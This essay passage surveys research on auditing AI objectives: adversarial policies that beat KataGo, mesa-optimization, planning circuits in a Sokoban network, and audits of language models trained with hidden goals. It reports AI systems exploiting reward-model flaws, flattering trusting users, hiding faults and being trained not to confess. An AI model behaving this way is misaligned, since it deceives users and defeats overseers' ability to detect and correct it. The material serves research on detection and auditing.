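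Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't lose this way, and trained a second opponent. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then captures the group. It won all 1,048 games against the patched version without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched version with 10 million visits per move, it won 72%. Yet the opponent plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still estimates a high chance of winning many moves after its position has become hopeless.

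Someone who knew only that KataGo plays to win would have predicted almost none of this. The opponents predicted KataGo's moves by querying its network, and they won much more often when their predictions were better. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the early-passing opponent won 15% of games if it predicted KataGo's replies from the policy head alone, and 88% if it simulated KataGo's whole search.

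I would be a stretch to say that KataGo has a hidden goal of losing circular groups.

More search makes KataGo's losses to adversarial opponents rarer, whereas a program whose objective was to lose would lose more often with more search. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so a faulty dynamics model can't be the cause either. The remaining cause is the policy and value heads, which misjudge positions that were rare in training. Winning is KataGo's effective objective in ordinary games, but nobody knew where that description stopped holding until Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find out.

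### Defences since then

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developer had already put the first in place by adding hand-made examples of circular groups to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds, each time training a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. For the third, they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of network.

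| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples (May 2024) | Circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, final attacker | Circular group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate attacker | Circular group | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate attacker | Circular group | 4,096 | 4% |
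| Transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, and defending against any one known attack took few resources. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. But its defence did not generalise to new versions of the same attack, even though people find all the versions about equally easy to handle.

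In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This repetition rule decides the game, and the network receives an input that marks the moves it makes illegal, but the network's evaluations of these positions don't vary with the rule.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a more recent account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says that with more examples in its training data, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because circular groups can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover them all.

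Wu's explanation is that the network relies on patterns that hold for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, but some apparent eyes are false. Players usually treat an eye as false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail for a group that forms a loop. People can learn the exception from a few examples, while the network seems to need a great many. A robot's critic could plausibly fail in the same way, by relying on a rule of thumb that works in every case its designers checked but not in others.

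### Planning inside a module

As far as anyone knows, KataGo's heads made mistakes without pursuing any other goal, but a trained part might also do some planning of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this possibility. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well on what the paper calls the base objective. If the resulting network also works by searching, and compares possible outputs by some internal criterion, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, and it may favour the same behaviour as the base objective throughout training but different behaviour afterwards.

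One objection to this definition is that the base objective scores whole networks while the mesa-objective scores options inside one network, so it isn't obvious what it means for them to agree. A reasonable reply is that we can still compare them by the outcomes they favour, as we would compare a robot that makes paperclips with one that makes staples. The comparison is easier in an explicit planner, because the written cost function already scores predicted outcomes.

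A mesa-optimizer seems most likely to appear in the proposal policy, because a network trained to imitate the results of a search may do well by learning a small search of its own. In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported evidence of this kind of look-ahead in the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. But a network can look ahead without having a separate goal, and this network's look-ahead may serve the same purpose as the search around it.

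The outer search also limits what a proposal policy with its own objective could do. Such a policy could leave out good plans, but the planner would still choose the best-scoring plan of those it considered. This protection depends on the critic being independent of the policy. In KataGo, the policy and critic are heads of one network, and both misjudge the gift positions.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

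A network can also learn to plan without being part of a planning system. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the inner workings of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network learned through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search algorithm.

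Its internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move in a particular direction from there. A researcher can therefore read the plan more or less directly from these channels.

Two experiments tested this. The first erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, so that the network could only recompute them from the current position. The share of levels it solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way caused a drop of 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The second experiment edited the channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked 86% of the time with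 the channels for boxes and 53% with those for the player, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The weights show how the network builds a plan. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. Obstacles put negative numbers on the grid, and these numbers spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. By scaling up the weights that extend paths, the researchers got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

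It is less clear whether Taufeeque and colleagues found a goal. They say that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that the path channels act as its learned value function. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the channels' values don't reflect a path's length. The network still tends to choose short paths because a short path connects a box to a target sooner and then wins out over competing paths. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths.

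The network's preference about path length is in its procedure, so an auditor who treated those numbers as its objective would conclude that it has no such preference and would predict its moves badly. The experiments located the plan convincingly, but they didn't find a separate place where the network stores the plan's goal. In Wentworth's terms, they redirected the search's output without retargeting the search. The network is also tiny by current standards, and 21 of its channels remain unexplained.

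### Whether there is a goal to find

Some philosophers would call the search for such a place misguided. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. They think attempts to do so measure only how well a formal model fits the system.

Under one behavioural definition, a mouse has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its movements. But if every path leads the mouse into a black hole, its behaviour can't show whether it is aiming for the black hole, because wandering at random would get it there just as well. Behaviour also may not show how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Auditors of planners face the same difficulties, for instance when a penalty is the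 same for every available option or when two cost terms always rise together.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goals, because different internal states can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

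This experiment seems too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. Networks with quite different weights can compute the same thing, so it is hard to tell from raw weights what a network computes. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which task it had learned. The Sokoban study revealed much more by examining activations and changing them.

The rest of the argument is better, and it counts against any claim to have found *the* goal of a trained network. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an effective objective, which only has to predict choices over a specified range of situations. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that several descriptions of a system's goals can be valid together if each predicts well in its own context. A planner's stated objective also differs from an inferred goal because it is a number that the program computes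 and uses to choose, regardless of how anyone describes it.

### Language models with planted goals

Language models have no such number to check, so researchers have tested auditors on models whose objective they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. "Do whatever reward models score highly" was a good description of its effective objective because it predicted the model's behaviour in new cases.

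Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and didn't find it. This is consistent with insiders having an advantage over outsiders, but it is one game with one model. The winning teams also had weights and data together, so we can't tell from this result which mattered more.

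Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, using 14 behaviours such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent audited each model by chatting with it, and could use one extra tool. The agent then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

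| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

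The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but without the second model's help they did no better than chat alone. Tools that read or change activations helped with some of the models trained on documents but did little for the rest. The best tool succeeded up to 86.6% of the time with models trained on documents, but it lost most of its advantage with models trained on conversations and then trained more thoroughly not to confess.

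Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which might use the tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to draw the right hypothesis from it. A stronger agent might therefore get more from the same tools. None of the listed tools gave the agent access to the training data, which the successful teams in the 2025 game had.

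Success in these tests also shows only a modest ability to predict behaviour. An auditor who correctly guesses "secret loyalty" has named the behaviour but might still not know which questions bring it out.

### Learned strategies in readable text

Another option is to store what a language model learns somewhere people can read it. Prompt optimization improves the model's written instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. In one such method, GEPA, a language model repeatedly revises the instructions to earn a higher reward. If the reward has a flaw, instructions that exploit it usually have to include a description of how to do so.

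Researchers optimized a model's instructions using three deliberately flawed rewards. One gave the model points for following hints towards wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. Another gave it points for agreeing with the mistaken ideas of trusting users but not of sceptical ones. In the third, the model had to criticise its own work and lost points for admitting faults. When the optimized instructions led to frequent cheating, they described the cheating in a clear majority of cases. The instructions for the second task, for example, told the model to check the user's history for signs of trust and then either confirm or debunk the idea. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

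Deleting the offending lines generally reduced the cheating and improved performance on the real task. An engineer can't delete a strategy stored in billions of weights the same way.

In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. The instructions may also omit cheating that the model already did before the optimization started. In a few cases, leftover phrases still caused some cheating after the main description was gone. Readable instructions depend on the model that follows them, much as a latent cost depends on its encoder, so an auditor also has to test them with that model.

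### What a written objective adds

Researchers studying KataGo could check its behavior against a written objective, which auditors of language models normally lack. Anyone can count the score and show that passing was a mistake. Similarly, Taufeeque and colleagues could notice that path length was missing from the network's value function because they had the training reward to compare it with. In the language-model audits, the researchers could grade the guesses only because they had planted the answers, which no one has done in the models that companies sell.

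Separating search from the learned network also makes faults easier to locate. KataGo lost less often when it searched more, which pointed to the network's heads as the problem. A flattering language model has no equivalent setting to adjust. But neither advantage let anyone predict KataGo's worst moves from its objective, and the attackers had to run its network to do that.

We can't estimate the size of the advantage from these studies, because they involve different systems, tasks and auditors. In a fairer test, researchers would train two robots for the same job, one as a planner with a written objective and one as a policy without one. They would plant the same unwanted preference in the planner's critic and in the policy's weights, then give similar teams equal time with each robot. The teams would have to name the preference and predict what the robots do in situations the teams hadn't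 seen. In a second version, researchers could hide the preference in a configurator, where there is the least direct evidence.
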